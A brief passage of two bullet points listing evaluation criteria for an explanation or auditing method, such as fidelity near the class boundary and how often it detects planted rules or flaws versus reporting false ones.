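- fidelity for important groups, near the class boundary and in new settings
- how often the method found planted rules or flaws, and how often it reported ones that were not there
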